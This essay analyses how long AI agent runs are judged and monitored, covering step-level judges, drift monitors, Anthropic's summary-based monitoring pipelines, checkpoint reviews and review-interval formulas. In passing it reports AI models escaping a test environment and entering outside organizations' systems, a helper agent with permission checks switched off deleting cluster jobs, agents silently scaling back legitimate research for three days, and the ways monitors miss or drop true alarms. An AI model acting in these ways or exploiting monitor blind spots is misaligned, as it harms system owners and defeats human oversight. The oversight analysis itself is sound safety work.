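*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went much further, with agent records of 32,000 to four million tokens. The records come from a guessing game in which the agent tries to identify a hidden item. A search tool returns lists of candidates, and after each wrong guess the game shows which attributes match. Because a program runs the game, it can also compute the right answer to any question about the record, such as how often a certain piece of feedback appeared or which items are still possible. Scores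 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 fell markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, to below 40% and 30% respectively at a million. Grok 4.1 still scored above 50% at two million.

Those models date from 2025, and current ones have very likely improved on the scores. What made a question hard is of more lasting interest. Fang and colleagues measured how many tokens a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence for one answer. They then compared GPT-4.1's accuracy on four groups of questions about records that were all 128,000 tokens long:

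| Source of the answer | Form of the tool's output | Tokens needed for the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game's feedback | Long lists, few turns | 536 | 68.2% |
| Game's feedback | Short lists, many turns | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Tool's output | Short lists, many turns | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Tool's output | Long lists, few turns | 11,440 | 25.3% |

The groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, but accuracy fell by more than half while the length of the record stayed the same. How much context a judge can use therefore depends on the question as well as on the model. A judge could reliably tell whether the library's agent deleted a certain file, because the answer may depend on one line of the trajectory. With the same record in its window, it could fail to tell whether the agent tested all its search indexes under the same conditions, which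 may depend on hundreds of lines of tool output.

Fang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, several kinds of external memory that supplied retrieved passages or condensed notes in place of the full history. At most lengths, the model did worse with these than when it read the full history directly. Each piece of feedback in the game rules out some items, so losing any piece can make the final answer wrong. For questions like this, giving a judge selected parts is riskier than giving it the full history, provided the history fits in its context window.

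In *EVIDENT* (2026), an evaluation of agents that use graphical interfaces, judges agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when they received raw screenshots. When an earlier step extracted the relevant evidence from the screenshots first, the same judges agreed with people on the same runs 89% to 97% of the time. Agreement improved for both short and long runs, so length can't fully explain the judges' difficulty with raw screenshots. However, the judge now depends on the extractor and loses any evidence it fails to record, a risk that layered summaries share.

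### A small error rate, 5,000 times over

Suppose the library finds a very good step-level judge, one that wrongly flags only one clean step in a thousand. Over 5,000 clean steps it will raise 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 false flags on average. If its errors are independent, the chance that a clean run passes without any flag is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7%. If the library rejects every run with a flag, it will reject more than 99% of the runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. The same judge would pass 95% of clean 55-step runs, so a trial on runs of *OSWorld-Pro*'s length would make it look excellent. To pass 95% of clean 5,000-step runs, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 100,000.

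In practice, a judge's errors are rarely independent. A judge that mistakes a routine command for a dangerous one may flag it every time the agent uses it. The average is still five false flags per run, but they cluster in some runs, so more of the others have none. This raises the pass rate but doesn't reduce the total number of flags that someone has to check.

In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) found the problem in runs that averaged only 7.9 steps. One guard they tested flagged a run if any step failed its check. It left just 3.4% of clean runs unflagged, which for runs of that length corresponds to a false alarm on about 35% of steps. Their own monitor left 99.1% of clean runs unflagged, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.11% per step, slightly worse than the library's imaginary judge. If that rate held, about 0.3% of clean 5,000-step runs would pass.

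Requiring more flags to reject a run is a poor solution. If the library rejected only runs with 11 or more flags, nearly 99% of clean runs would pass. But so would most runs in which the agent copied the borrowers' records in a single step, since one true flag added to five false ones makes only six.

It works better to have a second judge or a person check each flagged step with more of the surrounding record, much as METR's staff review the runs that software has picked out. If this second check dismisses 99% of the false flags, an average of 0.05 remain per run and about 95% of clean runs pass. Dismissing that many depends on the second judge making different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful if both use the same model. The second check will also dismiss some real faults. A person doing this check would have to examine 5,000 false flags for every thousand runs, which would take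 more than 400 hours at five minutes each. Step-level judging of very long runs is therefore more useful for choosing what to examine than for deciding which runs pass.

### Faults that no single step contains

Even a step-level judge with no false alarms would miss some faults, because every step in a run can be reasonable on its own. He et al. collected examples from desktop work, financial analysis and queries to medical databases. In 81 of their runs, the agent starts on the task, then drifts from it at a known step while still using ordinary tools in ordinary ways. It might review a whole configuration when the user asked for one fix, or export more patient records than the query required.

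They compared judges that saw different amounts of these runs, scoring them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of drifting runs that the judge catches. One judge scored 28.6% when it saw one step at a time and 32.3% with a window of three steps. A different judge, which received the full record after the run had ended, scored 29.5%. All three left at least 99% of clean runs unflagged, so their problem was missing the drift. The runs were short enough for any current model to read whole, and having the whole record made almost no difference.

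He and colleagues think this happened because the judges were checking for unsafe behaviour, and nothing in the runs was unsafe in the usual sense. Their own monitor first lists what the user's task requires. After each step, it estimates how far the agent has strayed from its permitted role, from the goal, and from the evidence it has. It scored 86.2%, but the comparison favours it, because the researchers designed the drifting runs around the same three categories and the other judges ran with default settings meant for other purposes. The result still shows that seeing more of a run is of little help to a judge that doesn't know what the run was supposed to do.

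The monitor's arithmetic shows how several harmless-looking steps can add up. It gives step t a deviation score uₜ and keeps a running total

sₜ = 0.85 sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

It raises an alarm if a single step scores above 0.75 or the total exceeds 0.65. In one run, the agent was asked to adjust the volume slider and had done so by step 4, but it then kept taking plausible confirmation steps that nobody had asked for. Steps 5, 6 and 7 scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.54, all well under the single-step limit. The total rose from 0.47 to 0.78 to 1.20, which triggered the alarm at step 6.

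In a similar financial task, the agent had its answer at step 5 and then added two cross-checks. The total peaked at 0.636, just too low to trigger an alarm. A careful analyst might well have made the same checks. The monitor generally did much worse on runs like this, where the agent seems to be making progress but isn't, with an average score of 34.3%. It did best on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that the job is finished.

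Deviations also fade quickly from the running total. After ten more steps, a deviation counts for a fifth of its original weight, and after 100 it counts for practically nothing. That suits a fault that builds up over a few consecutive actions. The library's false report, however, combines a sound measurement at step 300 with a wrong figure at step 4,900. The measurement would add nothing to the total even at step 300, because it was sound.

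## Summaries of summaries: Anthropic's usage monitor and a filter for coding runs

Suppose the library's evaluators shortened each of the run's 20 segments to a few pages. One judge could then read about the whole run, and might notice that the old search program's time was listed as 120 milliseconds at step 300 but 180 in the final report. Hierarchical summarization, which OpenAI applied to novels in 2021, lets one reader compare distant parts of a record in this way. Anthropic has used it since 2024 to look for misuse of its models. Researchers at Huawei use a similar method to select training material from coding runs.

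### From single interactions to a pattern of use

In October 2024 Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The company already ran classifiers, models trained to recognize particular kinds of harmful request, but Sumers and colleagues saw two gaps in them. A classifier scores each interaction separately, so it can miss a pattern that spans many interactions, such as a click farm. Classifiers also tend to find only the harms their developers anticipated, and nobody knew yet how people would misuse the new feature.

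The monitor first uses a model to summarize each interaction, which is a prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while its summary is a few hundred tokens of text. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window. A model then receives a batch, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down the kinds of activity and analyses possible harms. The model cites representative interactions and assigns a harm tier, following guidance that defines the tiers and gives examples. Anthropic also instructs it to flag plainly harmful activity that the guidance doesn't mention, which is how the monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

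Anthropic's staff use the tiers to decide what to review. A reviewer who agrees that a usage summary points to a possible violation reads the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user. The most harmful behaviour the staff found, apart from that of people known to be testing the system's defences, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

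Staff validated the first layer by comparing interaction summaries with the original prompts and responses. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale (yes, mostly, partially or no). "Mostly" allowed for minor flaws and counted as a pass. By that standard, 96% were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. In a batch of 500, those rates would leave about 20 summaries with a serious inaccuracy and ten with a serious omission.

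The second layer was harder to measure because a usage summary is mostly inferences about a pattern, which a rater can't check against one text. Anthropic checked these summaries while using them and found them very reliable. It also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' conclusions to measure how many flags were right and how many harmful cases the monitor flagged. But reviewers started from the usage summary and opened the originals only if the summary looked bad. If a summary had left out the harm, the reviewer would probably have agreed with the monitor that the user was harmless, and the comparison would have counted the monitor's mistake as a correct result.

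### Reading first, summarizing afterwards

Anthropic now also uses the method on its own agents, but in a different order. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors the agents that work for its staff, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a shortened version of the main passage. One monitor reads agents' outputs, including their reasoning. A second reads prompts as well as outputs, but only for 25% of cases in which a common coding agent might take an action with real impact and 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools, plus whatever the first monitor flags. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the tokens from these agents reach the second monitor at some point.

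After that, a further stage filters out common false alarms and uses hierarchical summarization to bring the most concerning actions to Anthropic's researchers, who review about 50 trajectories a week. In 2024, Anthropic summarized interactions because a model couldn't read many of them at once. In this pipeline, models have already read the originals, and the summaries help a few people decide where to spend their time, which longer context windows would not increase.

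Anthropic has also found a way to judge customers' conversations without summarizing them first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model still has the processed conversation in memory.

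With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't show how much misuse both models missed. Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, but each assessment covers one conversation, so someone still has to combine them to find a pattern spread over many. The library's agent could assess only the part of its run still in view.

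### How far the layers reach

A judge with a context window of C tokens can read C tokens directly. If a layer of summaries shortens the record by a factor of r, the same window covers r times as much of the original, and every further layer multiplies the coverage by r again. With d layers, one window covers about

C × r^d

tokens. A million-token window with one layer of summaries at 1,000 to 1 covers a billion tokens, or 50 runs as long as the library's. Two layers cover a trillion. OpenAI's tree of 2021 had to be deeper because its window held 2,048 tokens and each passage shrank only about fivefold, so by this formula a novel of 120,000 tokens needed three layers.

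Depth is therefore rarely the problem today, and an evaluator can usually use longer summaries. The library's 20 million tokens need to be compressed only 20 to 1 to fit into a million-token window, or 40 to 1 to fill half of it. At 40 to 1, each step of 4,000 tokens gets 100 tokens of summary, which is enough for an action and its main result. At 1,000 to 1, each step gets only four tokens, so the summary has to leave out most steps entirely and would probably omit the timing at step 300.

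### What the layers lose

If a decisive detail survives each layer with probability p, and the layers lose details independently, it survives all d layers with probability

p^d

At p = 0.9, a detail has a 90% chance of surviving one layer, 81% of surviving two and 73% of surviving three. But p varies greatly between details. If an agent deletes a file it had no right to touch, the deletion is alarming even when its segment is read alone, so a competent summarizer will almost always include it. The 120 milliseconds figure has a far lower p. If segment 2 contains 1,000 figures and the summarizer has room for 50, picked more or less at random, p is 0.05.

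Anthropic's 98% does not apply to details of that kind. The raters compared each summary only with the interaction it summarized, so they could not mark a summary down for omitting a detail that only other interactions would show to be important.

The click farm is a much easier case because its signs recur. Suppose each interaction summary had a one-in-ten chance of including a telltale sign. Over 100 interactions, the chance that at least one summary includes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Summaries of summaries are therefore good at finding what a user does repeatedly, which is what Anthropic built them for, but poor at preserving a single fact that only matters later.

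A later layer can also drop something that an earlier one caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April document on the same internal pipeline, reports that the second stage removed 95% of the first stage's flags. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, four reached the end of the pipeline. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but the second stage dropped both, probably because it concentrated on the risks that Anthropic considered most serious. That stage both filters and summarizes, so these losses can't all be attributed to summarizing, but they show that what gets through depends on what the later stage looks for. In the August figures, according to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of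 the tests it also lost most of the true alarms.

The formula leaves out the final reader, who may overlook a detail even if every layer of summary keeps it. If the reader notices it with probability q, the chance of catching the fault is q × p^d. Summarizing lowers p^d but can raise q, because the reader has less to read.

In Anthropic's tests, its monitor caught less bad behaviour when transcripts were longer. On a set of 20 difficult transcripts, it caught 87% of the bad behaviour. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each transcript, it caught 63%, and with another 200,000 tokens after the transcript, it caught 32%. Anthropic normally runs the monitor many times during a transcript, so the last figure is less representative of normal use. The set is also small, and newer models may do better. But if the figures held, a monitor reading summaries would catch more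 than one reading the longest version directly, provided that the summaries kept the decisive detail more than 37% of the time (0.32 / 0.87) and the fault was as easy to notice in the summary as in the short transcript.

A judge might therefore do better with summaries than with the full record, even when the full record fits in its context window. Summaries are a good choice for finding an alarming act among hours of routine work, where p is high, but a bad one for finding the 120 milliseconds, where p is 0.05.

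### Cutting a coding run at safe points

Unlike Anthropic's interactions, which come with natural boundaries, a long agent run has to be divided into parts. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose where to cut. The researchers, most of them at Huawei, wanted to train coding models on a small number of good agent runs. Their filter, STITCH, is meant to find the good runs and the good parts of mediocre ones.

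STITCH first uses a lightweight statistical model to estimate whether each run succeeded, based on features such as the number of lines changed, the share of tool calls that worked and the total tokens used. It discards the unpromising runs. A model judge then reads the rest in segments, because many are too long for its context window.

A careless cut can separate a command from its output. The first reader then sees a test with no result, the second sees a result with no test, and either may mark the agent down for it. STITCH calls a step safe to cut after if, for example, a tool has just returned its output or the user has just given a new instruction. It's unsafe while a tool is still running. If the previous cut came after step tₖ₋₁, the next comes after step

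tₖ = min(Sₖ ∪ {tₖ₋₁ + L_max})

where Sₖ is the set of safe steps at least L_min steps after the previous cut. In other words, STITCH cuts at the first safe point once the segment has reached its minimum length, and cuts at the maximum length if no safe point has come up by then.

Suppose the minimum segment length is 200 steps, the maximum is 250, and the last cut came after step 1,000. The agent starts a timing test at step 1,198 and gets the result at step 1,204. STITCH doesn't cut at steps 1,200 to 1,203 because the test is still running, so it cuts after step 1,204. If the test were still running at step 1,250, STITCH would cut there anyway. The rule counts steps, not tokens, so whoever sets the maximum has to allow for steps with very long outputs.

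The judge reads segment Bₖ together with a memory, mₖ₋₁, which is a short account of how things stood at the end of the previous segment. It produces a list of findings Fₖ and a new memory:

(Fₖ, mₖ) = f(Bₖ, mₖ₋₁)

The memory is empty at the start. Each finding describes one sub-task, identifies its first and last steps, and gives the agent's work on it a score from 1 to 10. In Ye and colleagues' examples, the agent scores high when it combines writing code with running tests, in the middle when it makes a mistake but notices and repairs it, and low when it never finds the cause of a bug and keeps adding new problems.

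After the judge has read every segment, a final step merges the findings and assesses whether the run as a whole followed a coherent strategy, completed the task, or showed signs of repeating steps without making progress. STITCH can then keep the sub-tasks that score above a threshold, even if the whole run was poor.

With such a memory, the judge of the library's last segment could catch the false report if the memory still contained the 120-millisecond figure. But the judge rewrites the memory after every segment, so a detail from segment 2 must survive 18 rewrites to reach the judge of segment 20. If each rewrite keeps the detail 95% of the time, its chance of surviving them all is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. The final step receives the findings from segment 2 directly, but they include the figure only if the judge recorded it when it read that segment. A chain of memories loses old details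 much faster than a shallow tree, unless the judge can identify which ones to keep.

### What the coding filter achieved

Ye and colleagues trained models on the items STITCH selected, which numbered 752 for Python, 391 for Java and 924 for ArkTS, Huawei's language for phone and tablet apps. For most tests, they also trained the same models by rejection sampling, the usual method, which keeps successful runs and discards the rest. The Python test has 500 software issues and the Java test has 128. For ArkTS, the models had to build 168 apps from scratch.

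| Model and test | Before training | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Python issues solved | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Python issues solved | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| GLM-4.7, Python issues solved | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5, Python issues solved | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, Java issues solved (Huawei's agent) | 37.5% | 38.3% | 43.8% |
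| MiniMax M2.5, Java issues solved (standard agent) | 22.7% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| GLM-4.7, ArkTS apps that compile | 42.8% | not tested | 61.3% |

STITCH beat rejection sampling wherever Ye and colleagues compared the two. The gain was largest for the smallest model and slight for the large models on Python, where they suspect the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. On Java with Huawei's agent, the model solved eight more issues than before training. The ArkTS gain is large, but there was no comparison, so it could come mostly from practice in a language the model had rarely seen.

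The results favour the filter as a whole but provide little evidence about judging in segments. Ye and colleagues did not test the segment reader without the statistical filter, or compare its scores with those of a person or a judge that read the whole run. That comparison might have been possible, since their training sequences were at most 81,920 tokens long, about a twelfth of a million-token window.

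A training filter can also tolerate mistakes that an evaluator can't. If STITCH throws away a good stretch of work, the model trains on a little less data, and if it keeps a bad stretch, hundreds of others dilute the effect. But an evaluator of the library's run has only that run to judge, so if one lost figure leads to the wrong verdict, there are no other runs to dilute the error.

### Citations, samples and second readings

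Citations allow a reader to check a summary against the record. Reviewers using Anthropic's monitor can follow them to the original prompts, and the step numbers in STITCH's findings could serve the same purpose. Citations work well against invented claims, because a reviewer who opens the cited prompt will see whether the activity took place. They don't help with omissions, since there is no citation for what a summary leaves out. They are also of limited use when a summary mentions an act but makes it sound harmless, because the reader has to be suspicious enough to follow the citation. Some analysis agents wrote summaries like this from transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

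Random samples don't depend on what the summarizer noticed, but they reliably catch only common faults. If 30% of a user's interactions belong to a click farm, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If the library's agent copied the borrowers' records in one step out of 5,000, a sample of 100 steps has a 2% chance of including that step.

Samples are more useful for estimating how often the summaries miss something. An evaluator who reads 300 randomly chosen cases that the monitor cleared, and finds none that it should have flagged, can be about 95% confident that it wrongly cleared fewer than 1% of all the cases it cleared. But this requires reading the traffic of people who have done nothing to attract attention, which Sumers and colleagues considered both a privacy problem and impractical at Anthropic's scale. A developer can sample its own tests more freely.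 Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the model scorers had missed.

When a detail's importance becomes clear only later, the most promising remedy is to search the record again with a new question. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that Anthropic then searched its own old transcripts for similar incidents and found three in which Claude had entered the real systems of other organizations.

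The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found missed transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

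A summary written in January to record Claude's performance in the exercise would have had little reason to include an IP address, which the full transcript still contained. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, so many of them may not have been read before the later review.

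The library could do the same for about $160, the cost of one pass through the trajectory. The report exists by the end of the run, so each of the 20 segment judges can be given a list of its claims and look for every measurement that bears on them. The judge of segment 2 would then look for the old program's speed and find that the 120 milliseconds contradicts the report. This would catch the false report without any judge reading segments 2 and 20 together. It would not catch a fault unrelated to the report's claims, and if the list of claims were long, the judges would again have difficulty finding many facts at once.

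It also requires someone to have kept the record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the helper agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check.

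## Reviewing at checkpoints: applications built over several hours

A checkpoint review can find a fault while the agent can still correct it, which a search of old transcripts cannot do. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), a post on Anthropic's engineering blog, gives one of the most detailed accounts of such reviews. It describes how Claude built complete applications from a prompt of one to four sentences, without human help. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when to call it.

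### Planner, builder and evaluator

Rajasekaran divided the work among three agents. One of them, the planner, turned the short prompt into a full product specification. The specification described the features and overall design but left out most technical detail, because a mistake there would have spread into all the later code.

The builder, which Rajasekaran calls the generator, wrote the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed what to build and how to check that it worked. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract, a list of testable criteria. The builder then started writing code. In one project, a program for making games, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for a single feature, the level editor.

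After each sprint, the evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets software control a web browser. It clicked through the features as a user would and checked the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the builder received a description of what was wrong.

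Rajasekaran used a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate model is also lenient, but it is easier to make strict. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, decided that they didn't matter, and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read some of its logs, look for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrite its instructions over several rounds before it was usable.

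Claude Opus 4.5 then built the game-making program twice from the same prompt.

| Set-up | Time | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appear on the screen but do not respond to the controls |
| Planner, builder and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | The game is playable, with flaws in its physics and levels |

The evaluator's findings were specific enough for the builder to act on. The evaluator reported, for example, that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. It missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reviews, because the planner had specified 16 features in ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted, and the three agents worked 18 times as long.

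### One long build instead of ten short ones

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints. The builder worked on the whole application continuously, and the evaluator reviewed it after the build instead of after every feature. The next test was to build a music production program that runs in a web browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
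| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First review | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second review | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third review | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

A review at the end replaced the stage-by-stage checks, although the builder resumed work after each of the first two reviews. The first review found that the program looked finished but lacked some core functions. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. More than a third of the building time came after the first review, and the three reviews made up about 8% of the cost.

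This is the most direct evidence so far that the need for decomposition is temporary. An earlier harness, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, divided the work even further. It regularly cleared the agent's context window and started a new agent from written notes, because the model tended to finish too early as the window filled up. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets, and Opus 4.6 could then work for over two hours without sprints. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's limits go out of date.

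However, the evidence is thin because it comes from single runs and one person's opinion of the results, and the application changed along with the model. Rajasekaran reports no run in which Opus 4.6 built the music program in sprints, so we can't tell whether reviews at each stage would have found more faults or avoided some of the rebuilding.

Rajasekaran also concludes that the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but was still worth using on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. Models have become much more capable since March 2026, but the tasks people give to agents have also become much longer.

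### What a reviewer sees at a checkpoint

A checkpoint reviewer usually receives the current code, the tests, the agent's progress notes and a list of changes since the last review. These are much shorter than the trajectory. In the library's run, 1,000 steps add four million tokens to the trajectory, but the search program and the notes might total only 100,000 tokens. The reviewer can also run the program, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did.

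The reviewer no longer sees the agent's abandoned attempts, its reasoning, or any output it didn't save. If the agent writes a test, sees it fail and deletes it before the next review, the test won't appear in the list of changes. If the agent copied the borrowers' records to an outside server, that wouldn't appear in the code either. Rajasekaran's evaluator is therefore doing a kind of outcome scoring, repeatedly, on an unfinished product. Because it also grades code quality, it has some chance of rejecting code that passes its tests but is unusable.

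Checkpoints could help a reviewer catch the false report in the library example. A reviewer who times the old search program at the first checkpoint can check the final report against that time, even if the agent has lost its own measurement. The reviewer has to realize early that the old program's speed will matter, but that isn't difficult when the task is to make the search faster.

Earlier versions can also be worth keeping. Rajasekaran had Claude design web pages in five to 15 rounds of building and review, and regularly preferred a middle version over the last one. The evaluator's criteria influenced the designs too, with a phrase about "museum quality" pushing them towards a similar look.

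*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes software that records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world, so that an agent can continue after a crash without repeating finished steps. This record preserves wrong results as well as right ones, so a saved version still needs to be reviewed.

### The notebook that nobody opened

Regular review doesn't help if reviewers look at the wrong thing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay on the August document, retells a case in which several Claude agents spent days on an experiment to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring program. Researchers followed their progress mainly through the scores, datasets and summaries.

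One agent became concerned that it was helping to get data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. According to the essay, the scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

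thezvi also describes the partial refusals and the three days before a manual review found them. He considers this mainly a failure of process, and asks whether Anthropic should want Claude to invent such methods without hesitation. Whatever the answer, the researchers didn't know for three days that the agents were no longer doing the task they had set.

The decision was in a notebook that anyone on the project could have read, so the length of the trajectory wasn't the obstacle. Checking the scores more often would not have helped, because they didn't measure whether the agents were still looking for new methods. A reviewer could have found this out by asking each day which new methods the agents had tried. The slow progress eventually raised suspicion, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument that people would notice a severe slowdown in a project. A smaller slowdown might have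 gone unnoticed for longer.

The essay warns that such cases will be harder to find if agents stop writing down their reasons. It recommends regularly feeding known faults into a monitoring system to check that it still raises an alarm. The library could do this by putting a bug into a copy of the search program and checking whether the reviewer finds it.

### How often to review

Frequent reviews take time, but infrequent ones let the agent build on its mistakes for longer. Suppose a review costs c hours, errors arise at a rate of e per hour, and all work done after an error is lost. With T hours between reviews, the reviews cost c/T hours per hour of work. An error occurs, on average, halfway through an interval, so it spoils T/2 hours of work before the next review. The total loss per hour is

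c/T + eT/2

which is smallest when

T = √(2c/e)

If a review takes six minutes (c = 0.1) and an error arises once every 20 hours (e = 0.05), the best interval is √(0.2/0.05) = 2 hours. Reviews and lost work then each take up 5% of the working time, 10% in total. Reviewing every half hour or every eight hours would raise the total to about 21%.

Engineers use the same formula to decide how often to save the state of a large computation. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to training AI models on 504 graphics chips. In one training phase, the system saved its state every 2.2 hours. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, close to the formula's assumed loss of half the interval, or 1.1 hours.

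Unlike a crash, an agent's error may go unnoticed until a reviewer finds it. If the reviewer can't tell when the error occurred, the agent has to redo the whole interval. Each error then wastes T hours of work instead of T/2, and the best interval falls to √(c/e), or about 1.4 hours in this example.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the best interval between checks when an agent has to go back after an error, and tested its predictions on GPT-6 Astra. They varied the resources each check required, and in every case the predicted interval used the fewest resources overall. They used a program to check each segment of work, so the experiment is less informative about reviewers who overlook errors.

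The simple formula assumes that errors arise at a constant rate, that every review costs the same, and that the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer has only a 50% chance of finding an error at each review, the error survives for one extra interval on average, and the best interval in the example falls from two hours to about 1.2. But if the reviewer misses the same kind of error every time, as the scoring program did with the agents' refusals, more frequent reviews won't catch it.

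The formula also assumes that an error spoils all the work after it, which was not true of the music program. Its first review found at least three missing functions after about two hours of building, or roughly 1.4 per hour. With reviews of about eight minutes, the formula gives an interval of 27 minutes between reviews. But the missing instrument panels didn't spoil the rest of the program, and the builder could add them later. A mistake in how the program stored songs would have done much more damage, because many later features would depend on that storage. The rate e should therefore count only errors that later work builds on. A late review may have been enough for Opus 4.6 because the model made few such errors.

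Human reviewers also benefit from intermediate checks. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster when they checked at points chosen with a mathematical model than when they checked only at the end, and 39 preferred the intermediate checks. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants who found a wrong result usually went back to the beginning of the record and read forward to locate the error. A longer interval between checks gives them more to read, which the mathematical model doesn't account for.

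More reliable agents need less frequent reviews, but the best interval between reviews grows more slowly than reliability. If errors become 100 times rarer, that interval grows only tenfold, from two hours to 20. A ten-hour run would need only a review at the end, but a 200-hour run would still need ten reviews.

Tasks also grow as agents improve. If an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate of e per hour, it has an even chance of finishing a run of 0.69/e hours without one. With e = 0.05, that is about 14 hours, enough for seven reviews at two-hour intervals. If e falls to a tenth of that, the agent can attempt runs of 139 hours with the same chance of success. The best interval grows only to 6.3 hours, so each run needs about 22 reviews. This rough model treats task length and the agent's working time as the same, which METR's time horizon does not. But it suggests that checkpoints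 could disappear from builds of a few hours but become more numerous on the longest tasks agents attempt.

Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than Opus 4.6, still benefited from dividing some work into steps. It processed much less input when it solved a whole chain of maths problems in a single call, but it was less reliable than when it worked step by step.

### Reviewing a large code change

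The time a review takes also depends on how much there is to read. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) relays advice that people should review no more than 200 lines of code per hour. At that rate, a 10,000-line change would take 50 hours. Reviewers also find a smaller share of the defects in large changes. Checkpoints help by dividing a large change into smaller ones as the agent writes it.

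Model reviewers seem to have the same difficulty. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models, most of them small, had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.80 on small changes, but only 0.04 to 0.07 on changes of more than 50 lines. The researchers recommend splitting large changes into chunks, such as one per function.

Size is probably not the only cause, however. Part of the test set was artificial, and the real changes, which were about 20 times as large, also contained formatting noise and interactions between files. The changes in the largest group were 150 to 600 lines long, which is still small for an agent that works for hours. The results therefore don't show how well current models would review the code from a multi-day run.

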